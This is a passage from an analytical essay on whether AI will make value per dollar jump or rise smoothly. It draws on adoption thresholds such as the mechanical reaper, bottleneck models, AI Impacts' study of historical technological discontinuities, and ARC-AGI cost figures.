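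AGI labour may have no such long run. If its supply were fixed, demand would grow as people gradually found more valuable work for it, and then settle. If demand were fixed, supply would grow as manufacturers built more chips and robots and learned to make them more cheaply, and then settle too. But neither is fixed. More supply encourages people to find new uses, and new uses encourage manufacturers to expand. Byrnes pictures this continuing until solar cells and factories cover the Earth. Someone who thinks mainly about demand will expect AGI labour to stay expensive because it is so useful, while someone who thinks mainly about supply will expect it to become as cheap as the chips and electricity it runs on. Byrnes thinks each is assuming that one process is faster than the other, and needs to give a reason.

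Whether the price of AI labour rises or falls depends on whether spending grows faster than capacity. Suppose that people will spend $100 million a year on AI labour whatever its price, and that existing chips can supply 10 million hours a year. The price is then $10 an hour. If capacity doubles every year while spending triples, the price rises to $15 after one year and $22.50 after two. If spending instead grows by 50% a year, the price falls to $7.50 and then to about $5.60. If an hour costs $1 to supply, chip owners make a large profit in both cases, though their profit per hour shrinks in the second. Even if everyone knows all the facts and the price balances supply and demand every day, investment is still out of equilibrium, because nobody can build chips fast enough.

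As long as demand stays ahead, higher spending does not absorb the gain, and value per dollar of total cost can remain far above 1 for years. But this process does not make it jump, because supply, demand and price all change gradually. An abrupt start would need one of the causes already described, such as a late discovery or a sudden fall in cost. Delays can also make research spending fluctuate. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) links such fluctuations to the time it takes for the results of a race to come in.

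One reader replied to Byrnes that the ordinary theory of supply and demand already covers his case. AGI increases both the demand for AI labour and the supply of it, so the quantity rises, and the price rises or falls depending on which increase is larger. When manufacturers learn to make chips more cheaply, that counts as a further increase in supply. On this view, it makes no difference whether supply or demand settles sooner.

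Byrnes answered that comparing the strength of two shifts requires each to have an end point, and here each end point depends on how far the other shift has gone. The reader accepted that the picture of a race made sense, but added that AI labour is not one commodity with one price, so the result might differ between kinds of work. The two accounts agree that the price on any given day is where demand meets existing supply, but they differ on whether there is a long-run price to forecast. The reader's method gives one if either process eventually slows down, for example because people run out of valuable new uses for AI labour or manufacturers run out of materials. Until then, forecasting value per dollar requires an estimate of how fast factories can grow relative to the uses for their products, which neither Byrnes nor the reader gave.

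## Whether differences among users and tasks smooth the threshold

The army in the gun example is a single buyer with a single threshold. But AI labour, as Byrnes's reader pointed out, is many commodities, and most new products have many kinds of buyer. Each buyer switches when the product becomes worth more to them than its price. Because buyers can reach that threshold at different times, the number of users can rise gradually even if each buyer switches abruptly.

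### A thousand thresholds

Suppose a new machine has 1,000 possible uses, and people spend $1 a year on each. The old method gives 1 unit of value per dollar. The machine doesn't help with a use until it passes that use's threshold, after which it gives 8 units per dollar, the same jump as when the steel for the fast gun arrived in year 7. If the machine has passed the thresholds for a fraction F of the uses, the average value per dollar is 1 + 7F.

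The table compares thresholds spread evenly over ten years with thresholds that all fall within the fifth year.

| End of year | Spread: uses past threshold | Spread: value per dollar | Bunched: uses past threshold | Bunched: value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.7 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 400 | 3.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 500 | 4.5 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 8 | 1,000 | 8 |

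When the thresholds are spread out, the machine passes one every three or four days. The first crossing raises the average by 0.7%, which is about eight months of progress in a field that had been improving by 1% a year, and too little to count as a jump. But the average rises by 70% in the first year, which is a sharp kink in the trend. When the thresholds are bunched, the machine passes nearly three a day. Each crossing is still small, but annual measurements would show an eightfold jump.

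These figures assume that the machine improves every day. If the manufacturer releases a new version only once a year, a hundred of the 1,000 uses cross their thresholds together even when the thresholds are spread over ten years, and the first release delivers about 50 years of progress at once. If all 1,000 had crossed together, it would have delivered about 200 years. Differences among users shrink the jump but don't always remove it.

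### The mechanical reaper

Economic historians have argued for decades about a threshold of this kind in the adoption of the reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. Obed Hussey patented one in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick another in 1834, but American farmers didn't buy them in large numbers until the mid-1850s (Rhodes 2016, *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*). The traditional explanation was the Crimean War, which limited Russian grain exports and drove up the price of wheat. In 1966 the economist Paul David proposed another explanation, that most farms had been too small.

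A farmer who harvested by hand paid wages for every acre. A reaper saved part of those wages, but it cost the same on a small farm as on a large one. The threshold acreage is therefore the reaper's yearly cost divided by the wages it saves per acre. If a reaper costs $30 a year and saves 65 cents an acre, it pays on farms with more than about 46 acres of grain. If wages rise by a fifth, the threshold falls to about 38 acres.

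David's own estimate for the start of the 1850s was also 46 acres, according to *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, a paper on reaper sales in and around Virginia. The threshold exceeded the average farm's wheat acreage by 21 acres in 1849–53, but by only 5 acres over the next four years. Farms were growing as grain production moved to the Midwest, but David gave more weight to wages, which rose relative to the price of reapers because railway builders were competing for workers.

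Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, compared the threshold with the whole range of farm sizes in Ontario, because the average alone can't show how many farmers should have bought a reaper. If every farm had been average, nobody would have bought one while the average was 5 acres below the threshold, and everybody would have when the gap closed. With a range of farm sizes, adoption should follow an S-shaped curve, with slow growth at first, then a rush, then a slow approach to saturation. There should also be a critical region in which changes in wages or farm size that previously made little difference have a much greater effect.

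Suppose the sizes of 1,000 farms follow a bell curve with an average of 30 acres and a standard deviation of 10. If the threshold falls from 60 acres to 55, the number of farms above it rises from about 1 to 6. If it falls from 35 to 30, the number rises from 309 to 500, so the same five-acre fall adds nearly forty times as many buyers.

Ontario's farmers adopted the reaper mainly in the 1860s. Canada's annual output of farm implements, of which the reaper was then the most important, rose from $413,000 to $2,685,000 between the censuses of 1861 and 1871, then by only 64% over the following decade. The first rise was steep, but it took years. Pomfret concluded that better designs had contributed most to it, followed by larger farms, then wages and machine prices. David had put wages and prices first, which Pomfret attributed to David's use of averages.

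Later studies also challenged the threshold itself. Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, sampled McCormick's sales ledgers and found that farmers had bought 24% of the reapers jointly in 1854 and 23% in 1859. Others hired a neighbour's machine by the acre. Olmstead (1979), in *The Diffusion of the Reaper*, added that more realistic values for two of David's assumptions raise the threshold by about 93%, which would take it from 46 acres to nearly 90. At that threshold, few farmers could have justified buying a reaper for their own grain alone. Yet Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, found a surprisingly large number of small farmers among the early buyers, and credited local markets for reaping with speeding up adoption.

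Sharing weakens David's explanation, but it also removes one of the differences that would make adoption gradual. A farmer who can hire a reaper for 60 cents an acre needs to know only whether it saves more than 60 cents in wages, and the answer is the same for 10 acres as for 100. If every farm in a district pays the same wages, all of them could switch in the same season, provided there are enough machines. Differences in terrain, wages and access to a machine then have to do the smoothing. (Pomfret found no evidence that farmers in Ontario shared reapers.)

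Farmers could also cross the threshold by planting more wheat, and Olmstead noted that owning a reaper might lead them to do so. A farmer with 40 acres of wheat and room for 50 could sensibly buy a reaper that pays for itself only above 46 acres. Counting existing acreage therefore understates how many farms are close to the threshold.

Differences in size also mean that only some buyers get a jump in value per dollar. On the earlier figures, a farm with 46 acres saves $30 in wages by spending $30 on a reaper, so its value per dollar stays at 1. A farm with 92 acres saves $60 for the same $30. If no working reaper was for sale the year before, its value per dollar jumps from 1 to 2.

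### Workers of different skill

AI Impacts uses such differences between people and between tasks to answer the human-competition argument. It allows an exception where someone must hire either the person or the machine for everything, and it would reconsider if people were found to be nearly equal in some ability that matters for almost everything.

But a wide range of skill does not guarantee a gradual change. Suppose the worst translator scores 50 on some test and the best scores 100. A machine that gains 5 points a year takes ten years to go from the worst translator's level to the best's, while one that gains 50 points a year takes one year. These correspond to the two cases in the earlier example of the thousand uses. AI Impacts' reply therefore needs an estimate of how fast machines will cross the human range as well as how wide it is.

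### When one step holds up the rest

The discussion so far has assumed that each use pays off independently of the others, but in many products one bad step ruins the whole product. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this in 1993 with his O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The simplest version multiplies together the chances that each step goes right.

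If a product needs ten steps and a machine gets each step right half the time, the whole product works about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it works 11% of the time, and at 99% it works 90% of the time. Improving each step from 50% to 80% therefore adds 11 percentage points to the success rate, while the smaller improvement from 80% to 99% adds about 80. If nine steps are already perfect and the tenth works 5% of the time, only improving the tenth step can help.

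A person can usually do the steps that the machine can't. Suppose a job worth $500 has ten steps, each of which costs $50 for an hour of a person's time or 50 cents by machine.

| Steps done by machine | Cost of the job | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | 1 |
| 1 | $450.50 | 1.1 |
| 5 | $252.50 | 2.0 |
| 8 | $104 | 4.8 |
| 9 | $54.50 | 9.2 |
| 10 | $5 | 100 |

Automating the first step raises value per dollar by 11%. Automating the last one, which is no bigger, raises it almost elevenfold.

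Christiano answered this argument in *Takeoff speeds*. He expects that people will be improving a process's output only modestly by the time they leave it completely, so their leaving will not suddenly remove a bottleneck. This holds if machines can already do the last task people do, but less well or at a higher cost.

Suppose the machine can do the tenth step from the start, at a cost that halves every year. It replaces the person when its cost for that step reaches $50, at which point the whole job still costs $54.50. The job costs $29.50 a year later and $17 the year after that, so value per dollar rises from 9.2 to 17 to 29, which is very fast growth but not a jump. As with the fast gun, whether there is a jump depends on whether people can buy the missing piece at a high price before they can buy it at a low one. If no machine can do the tenth step at any price until one does it for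 50 cents, the elevenfold jump remains.

### Writing code and releasing software

Programming provides recent evidence on what happens when machines speed up only some steps. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and collaborate on code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers one year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

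| Measure of output | Multiple after adopting all three generations |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at each stage closer to the user. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work people still do to review the code and launch the product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. If code becomes 10% cheaper relative to human effort, then, producers use only about 2.5% more code for each hour of that effort. Autocomplete by itself raised releases by 10%, and agents that work alongside developers raised them by 20%. Together these account for the whole increase, so agents that work alone had apparently added little to releases by then, although they had raised commits.

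The gain shrinks again when the software reaches the public. New apps have become more common since mid-2025 on three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, with little change on the fourth. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps don't attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The data do not cover software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could lie.

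Lines of code per dollar may therefore have jumped while useful software per dollar rose only a little, as we would expect if human review is the bottleneck. We can't infer from this whether the remaining gain will arrive all at once, because that depends on how machines take over the reviewing.

### Bottlenecks in research

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models how much progress a fixed research budget buys, which is a form of value per dollar. Progress in the model is an average of the output of many tasks, and a number θ determines which kind of average. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, and at θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest values. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1 and one of them rises to a million, the ordinary average rises to about 500,000, but the harmonic mean rises only to just below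 2.

Jones mostly uses θ = −1. His earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ in hundreds of fields and found a median of about −1, though it looked at differences among researchers rather than among machines. Jones also notes that a computer needs a minute for a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but that economists' understanding has not advanced nearly as fast.

Suppose machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive at their present tasks. With θ = −1, those tasks also caused a third of the delay. Removing that delay makes research 1.5 times as fast. Moving the money saved to the remaining tasks makes it 1.5 times as fast again, so progress per dollar rises by a factor of 2.25. If AI does only half of the machines' tasks, and microscopes, telescopes and other equipment do the rest, the factor is 1.44.

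Progress can accelerate much more if machines also take over tasks from human researchers. The table applies Jones's formula to a field where machines start with half of the tasks and a third of the spending.

| Human tasks that machines take over | Gain if machines become infinitely productive | Gain if machines become 100 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 4 | 3.4 |
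| 50% | 9 | 6.8 |
| 90% | 225 | 59 |
| 99% | 22,500 | 188 |
| 100% | unlimited | 225 |

Jones defines transformative AI as a tenfold acceleration, which is impossible until machines take over about half of the human tasks, however good they are at the others. After that, the gains come quickly. But the last 1% of human tasks is a dramatic bottleneck only if the machines are almost infinitely good at everything else. If they are 100 times as productive as today's machines, taking over the last 1% raises progress per dollar by about 20%, because a laboratory can already concentrate its human effort on the few tasks that still need it. This supports Christiano's reply, at least when machines take over the tasks in small portions.

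Fields would also reach the steep part of the table at different times. Jones expects very capable AI to speed up research enormously in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, but perhaps only modestly in drug development or particle physics, which rely on experiments. He adds that rapid progress in a few industries raises the productivity of the whole economy by only a limited amount, because the slow industries come to matter more.

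These differences smooth the total as long as different jobs are held up by different things. A drug developer may be waiting for trial results, and a software company for someone to review its code. But the same limitation could hold up many jobs. Jones suggests that AI's ability to check its own work may be critical to its use in more tasks, since people now do much of the checking at considerable cost. If many kinds of work need AI that can reliably check its own work, their thresholds will be close together, however much they differ in other ways.

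## What the history of technology shows

If spending usually rises to offset the gain from a usefulness threshold, past inventions should have produced many jumps in speed, size and power but few in value per dollar. AI Impacts' study of past trends, which includes transatlantic flight and missiles, can be used to test this prediction.

### Thirty-eight trends

AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly. Many came from members of the public, some of them hoping for a reward, and the researchers found others by searching Google for graphs with sudden rises. They pursued the suggestions for which they could find historical data. By April 2020 they had studied 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the size of warships to the price of books. (Grace's summary also gives the number as 37.)

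AI Impacts measured each new record by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represented. It counted 88 jumps of ten years or more, including 39 of at least a century. But many of these occurred in short or erratic trends, where a record far above the trend is not very surprising. Only ten events both produced more than a century of progress at once and clearly departed from the earlier trend.

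| Year | Event | Measure | Size of jump (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* steamship | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
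| 1918 | Paris Gun | Greatest altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Highest temperature for conducting without resistance | 140 |

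Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contain at least one of these events. The researchers picked trends because they looked abrupt, so AI Impacts treats this figure as a loose upper bound on the chance that an ordinary technology will jump. Even in this selection, large and clear jumps accounted for only about 14% of a trend's total progress on average.

Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in growth rate at some point, and in fourteen of them one of these changes coincided with a jump, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Around 1987, for example, the record temperature for superconductors went from rising by 0.41 degrees a year to rising by 5.7. Someone who buys a technology when its performance jumps may therefore be buying just before it gets much better.

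### Features, performance and value

AI Impacts also sorted its measures by how close they come to what people want. A "feature" is a good quality that is not the main point of the product, such as the size of a ship. A "performance proxy" roughly captures the main point, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. Only a "value proxy", which roughly captures the benefit after costs, comes close to value per dollar. The real price of books is an example.

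| Kind of measure | Trends | Trends with any jump | Trends with a jump of over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical features, such as the intensity of light | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others, including measures of value | 8 | 1 | 1 |

None of the measures of value jumped, which is what Grace guessed and what the case for continuity predicts. But there were only three such measures, and Grace warns that they were particularly hard to track, so the researchers could easily have missed a jump.

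The count alone is weak evidence. Of the other 35 trends, 20 had a jump. If measures of value were just as likely to jump, there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the three did. For jumps of more than a century, which 15 of the 35 trends had, the chance is about 19%.

The contrast between features and performance rests on more data, though less than it seems. Product features account for 73 of the 88 jumps, but at least 20 of those come from four closely related measures of the height of buildings and other structures. A single pyramid can set records on several of these measures at once.

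Features can also jump because somebody overpays for them. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that size was a good idea. Its owners never filled its holds and lost money on it for years, then sold it to new owners who used it to lay telegraph cable. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years. Germany used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away, firing shells 25 miles into the air. The gun carried a small payload, wore out its barrels and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun had been feasible for some time but not worth building.

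Brunel and the German army got a spectacular jump in a feature but poor value for their money, like an army that buys the fast gun in year 0 for 1,600. Features would therefore jump more often than value even if investors were bad at judging what a technology is worth, so the difference in how often they jump doesn't show that spending rises to match the prize and stops there.

### Nuclear weapons

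Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the energy of the same weight of TNT to just under twice as much. In 1945, the Fat Man atomic bomb released about 4,500 times the energy of its weight in TNT. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate if that progress was exponential, and more than 3,000 years if it was linear.

The pattern for cost is very different. AI Impacts estimated the cost, in 2014 dollars, of producing an explosion equivalent to a ton of TNT.

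| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent | Tons of TNT equivalent per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 | 179 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 | 95 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, unit cost | $16,800 | 60 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, total cost | $111,000 | 9 |

For the unit cost, we assumed that one more bomb cost about $335 million and exploded with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT. For the total cost, we divided the $20 billion that the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build the bomb, among nine bombs of that size. Even when we counted only the unit cost, the atomic bomb gave less explosive energy per dollar than TNT. When we counted only the unit cost of the fast gun, its value per dollar rose fiftyfold.

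These figures are weak. The $335 million comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asks a pilot whether he knows what the bomb cost, and the pilot answers "About $25 million" (in 1945 money). AI Impacts assumed that all nine bombs had the same power. The prices of TNT and ammonium nitrate come from around the end of the First World War and cover only the explosive filling, whereas the atomic figures cover whole bombs. If the filling made up less than about 62% of the cost of a finished TNT bomb, an additional atomic bomb was a cheaper way to produce the same energy. On total cost, the atomic bomb would still have been more expensive unless the filling made up less than about a tenth of the TNT bomb's cost.

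AI Impacts also found no long record of the price of explosives, so it could not calculate whether energy per dollar jumped. The cost of nuclear explosives later fell. An American plan from 2013 implies about $400 per ton, although some of those weapons may have been refurbished. If that figure is even roughly right, nuclear weapons were like the fast gun in that a buyer paid a very high price at the start and the cost then fell over a long period.

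Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, argues that the need for a critical mass, the minimum amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, explains very little of the jump in energy per kilogram. Older explosives also used chain reactions, but chemical ones, and the jump occurred simply because no natural source of energy lies between chemical and nuclear reactions. She also points out that physicists discovered fission only in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if engineers had made nuclear weapons gradually more powerful over those seven years, explosives would have gained about a thousand years of progress per year.

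Before 1938, no government could have bought an atomic bomb at any price, because nobody knew that one was possible. A late discovery can make value per dollar jump if costs have been falling in the meantime, as they were for the unnoticed fast gun. The bomb's costs had not fallen far enough to make it cheap. About 90% of the Manhattan Project's money went on building factories and producing the nuclear material, an industry that hardly existed before. The bomb was still expensive when it arrived, so its low energy per dollar is not good evidence that spending generally absorbs the gain from a threshold.

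### What the bomb was worth

A more basic objection is that the United States was not trying to buy energy. Measuring the bomb by its energy per dollar leaves out the fact that a single aircraft could now destroy a city.

Suppose a bomber carries 5 tons of TNT and each flight costs $200,000 in fuel, wear and lost aircraft. Delivering 20,000 tons takes 4,000 flights, which adds $40,000 to the cost of each ton. TNT then costs about $50,500 per ton delivered, three times as much as the atomic bomb. The atomic bomb needs only one flight, which adds $10 per ton.

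But energy isn't the same as destruction either. The area that a blast wrecks grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, because much of the energy of a big explosion goes into flattening the centre more thoroughly than necessary. A 20,000-ton explosion therefore wrecks only about 740 times the area of a one-ton explosion. To wreck the same area with one-ton bombs, an air force would need 740 of them and 148 flights, at a total cost of about $37 million. The atomic bomb costs $335 million, nine times as much. (This ignores fire and radiation.)

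The atomic bomb costs a third as much as TNT per unit of energy delivered, but nine times as much per unit of area destroyed. Neither measure includes the effect on an enemy's willingness to fight, which mattered most to governments. According to a Brookings study that AI Impacts cites, officials considered nuclear weapons relatively inexpensive by 1950, but nobody ever checked whether they were right.

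The government paid about $20 billion without being sure that the bomb would work, so it presumably expected the bomb to be worth at least that much. In the government's estimation, value per dollar of total cost was therefore at least about 1. It could have been 1.1 or 100, and the objection is right that we can't determine which from energy per dollar.

### The cotton gin and penicillin

Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibres from the seeds, is famous for making cotton hugely profitable in the American South. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* estimates that it brought 10 to 25 years of progress in the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day. Two earlier advances, dated to 1747 and 1788, look like jumps of more than a thousand years of progress each, but the records are so patchy that the researchers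 may have missed the machines in between.

Growers cared more about the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton. That cost depended on the price of the machine, the animals or water that drove it, the skill it required and the quality of the fibre. Whitney's gin damaged the fibre, but it could handle short-staple cotton, which was easier to grow and had been hard to clean. AI Impacts had no figures for this broader measure, so it looked at what growers did. Most plantations had one of the new gins within five years, which suggests a substantial gain. Yet some growers still used the old foot-powered gins sixty years later, and American cotton production, already rising fast before 1793, followed much the same trend afterwards.

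AI Impacts therefore doubts that value per dollar jumped by a large amount, though it may have jumped moderately. The old gins' survival is weaker evidence than it looks because, as with the reaper, a machine can be worth its price on only some farms. Value per dollar could have jumped for the plantations that bought the new gin at once. The production figures are not decisive either, since cheaper cleaning might have taken years to affect how much cotton people planted.

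AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* reports that American syphilis cases fell by about 80% in the fifteen years after 1941, but the largest drop in any year equalled only four years of earlier progress. Syphilis deaths were already falling quickly by 1940, two years before American firms had made enough penicillin to treat ten people.

Penicillin also does not seem to have cured a larger share of the syphilis patients who completed treatment. The earlier treatment, arsenic and bismuth, reportedly cured more than 90% of those who finished it. But it took about a year and could poison the patient, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough of the drugs to be cured. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone could finish.

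A patient deciding whether to start treatment would have cared about the overall chance of a cure. With arsenic and bismuth it was about 90% of a quarter, or 22%. In early results with penicillin, 85% of patients had no signs of infection in their blood after eleven months, nearly four times as many, though the figure later fell to 60%. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and syphilis* suggests that a fourfold gain like this could be worth at least thirty years of progress if treatment had improved little since the arsenic drug Salvarsan appeared in 1910, but the researchers lacked the data to check.

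Penicillin's possible jump appears on a measure closer to value but not on narrower ones, such as the cure rate among patients who finish treatment. Explosives showed the reverse pattern. Penicillin also spared patients most of a year of unpleasant treatment, a benefit that even the overall chance of a cure doesn't count. Still, Salvarsan had been a huge improvement on mercury, which killed many patients, so penicillin may have continued a steep trend. AI Impacts tentatively guesses that there was no large jump in the full cost of treatment, including side effects.

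The price of books, another measure of value in the study, is just as hard to interpret. It fell sharply after the invention of the printing press, but it had fallen about as sharply not long before, supposedly because paper had replaced parchment. Grace therefore did not count the later fall as a clear jump. "No jump" on a measure of value can mean that the price fell steeply but the researchers could not determine the earlier trend.

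### Poor first versions

Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, draws on his research at AI Impacts to argue that the first versions of new technologies almost always have very little practical value. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't make enough to save the first patient.

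The transatlantic telegraph of 1858 took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed within weeks. Grace estimates that a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The telegraph therefore brought 2,085 years of progress for sending a sentence but none for sending a long report.

Korzekwa explains this by how engineers work. To get a bomber across the Atlantic, they concentrate on range and sacrifice whatever else they can. Designing a machine that is also practical takes longer, so a rival will probably finish first.

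If first versions are usually this poor, value per dollar is unlikely to jump on the day an invention first works. The jump could still come later, because Korzekwa also finds that new technologies tend to improve very quickly. The maximum intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, but about every six months for more than fifteen years after the invention of the laser in 1960. At that pace, a product released two years after its predecessor would be sixteen times as good.

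Nuclear weapons are Korzekwa's clearest exception. The Manhattan Project had to work fast, in secret and with very scarce material, so its engineers solved many practical problems before they tested anything. Korzekwa thinks a government effort costing many billions might do the same with an important new AI capability, so that even the first version would have great strategic value. Large, concentrated spending could make an invention's arrival more abrupt for everyone outside the project. But if the spending is large enough, value per dollar of total cost need not jump.

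Korzekwa also gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that people overlook large prizes. He attributes a ten-year delay in developing penicillin largely to widespread scepticism and misunderstanding. Patients would surely have paid a great deal for the drug in that time. However, his patterns come mostly from technologies that people had already suggested as examples of abrupt progress, and he thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one of the four is mostly wrong.

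### A less selective list

Estimating how common jumps are requires a sample of technologies that nobody chose for being abrupt. For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, read briefly about each and judged whether its history contained a jump. He thought that 19 had one, 13 might have and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the jumps "big", or 24% of the list.

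This rate is lower than AI Impacts' 32%, but surprisingly high for a list that wasn't compiled to find jumps. Sempere's standard was looser because he relied on his own judgement instead of calculating years of progress, and he admits that his interest in jumps may have led him to see too many. He guessed that a closer study would confirm about a third of his big jumps as large and clear, which would leave 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8%.

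A reply from the AI Impacts side includes a rough check on that guess. AI Impacts had examined eight of the technologies on the list, and Sempere had marked seven of those as plausible big jumps. The project found large and clear jumps in three. If three sevenths of Sempere's twelve big jumps held up, about five of the 50 technologies, or 10%, would have had one. According to the reply, many of his entries are also broad fields, such as robotics. A field with dozens of technologies has many chances to produce a jump, so the rate for any one product or measure should be lower.

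Sempere did not separate jumps in performance from jumps in value. One of his examples, aluminium, became far cheaper after chemists found better ways to produce it in the 1880s. This may well have been a jump in value per dollar, but it came from a sudden fall in cost and did not require the metal to cross any threshold in usefulness.

### Choosing the measure afterwards

Gwern Branwen objects to this kind of research because someone who searches enough archives and tries enough variables can make almost anything look continuous. Even coronavirus cases rose along a smooth curve. Branwen would rather ask whether a change was abrupt for other large groups and their decision-making. For instance, European shipbuilding may have progressed gradually, but the change would hardly have seemed gradual to the Aztecs.

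This is a strong objection to the argument that progress must be continuous because some measure of it is smooth. It is less damaging to AI Impacts' case for continuity, because AI Impacts chooses value per dollar as its measure on theoretical grounds, before anyone looks at the data. But researchers can rarely observe value per dollar and have to use a proxy. For explosives they used energy per dollar, and if that is a bad proxy, we can't infer anything about value from its smoothness.

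Searching through many measures can also turn up jumps that don't matter. AI Impacts gives the example of weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street, which soared when her household found a cheap supplier. For the cotton gin alone, it lists measures ranging from the cotton cleaned per minute in perfect laboratory conditions to the number of workers injured. Both sides therefore need to name their measure in advance. Branwen's question about the Aztecs is important for anyone worried about sudden shifts in power, but it concerns who was surprised. A technology that shocked everyone else may have brought no sudden gain in value for money to the people who had paid for it all along.

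The ten large events show that performance can leap centuries ahead of its trend, which confirms one part of the case for a jump. They don't show which of the two cases is right, because the case for continuity also implies that performance jumps when buyers switch to a new technology. The cases differ over what happens to value per dollar when people could have bought the technology earlier at a higher price. To settle that, a historian would need a long record of what a product was worth and what people spent on it, before and after it crossed the threshold. AI Impacts had no such record for any of its three measures of value.

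A more practical test would compare trends by how much effort people put into them. If spending smooths progress, jumps should be rarer in measures that many people are paying to improve than in those few people care about. Grace lists this among the questions her study left open. The study's two AI trends, the strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition, had no jumps of more than ten years, but two trends are too few to show whether effort was the reason.

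## What the prices and uses of AI show

AI comes closer than explosives or cotton gins to providing the record that AI Impacts lacked. Developers publish their models' prices, and independent testers publish the models' scores and often what the tests cost to run. Test scores are only a proxy for what buyers care about, but together with prices they can be used to check the steps of each argument. The case for continuity depends on new capabilities being expensive when they first appear, and the argument that producers capture all the surplus depends on sellers charging more when a model becomes more useful.

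### The cost of solving a puzzle

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. Most people find the puzzles easy, but language models' best score rose only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI presented a preview of its model o3. According to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, the preview scored 87.5% when it made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. The estimated cost was $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person to solve one.

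With only six attempts per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7% at a cost of about $26. The last 12 points took about 172 times as much computing. People could buy the capability long before it was worth the price, as the case for continuity requires. An army that bought the fast gun in year 0 would have paid 16 times what it was worth, and anyone who bought puzzle solutions from o3 would have paid about 900 times what a person charged.

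The estimate is rough because the preview was never on sale, so ARC Prize used the price of another OpenAI model. In June 2025 ARC Prize raised its estimate for the cheaper run from $26 to $200 per puzzle, and at that rate the expensive run would have cost about $34,000. The o3 that OpenAI began selling in April 2025 was a different model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) adds that customers couldn't buy the amount of computing that the preview had used.

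A year after the preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher for $11.64 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize results that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) gives the most recent cost for a similar score, using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Date | Solver | Score | Cost per puzzle | Puzzles solved per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
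| Throughout | A person (assuming no mistakes) | 100% | $5 | 20 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 | 0.02 |
| June 2025 | o3 as sold, high setting | 60.8% | $0.50 | 122 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | 8 |
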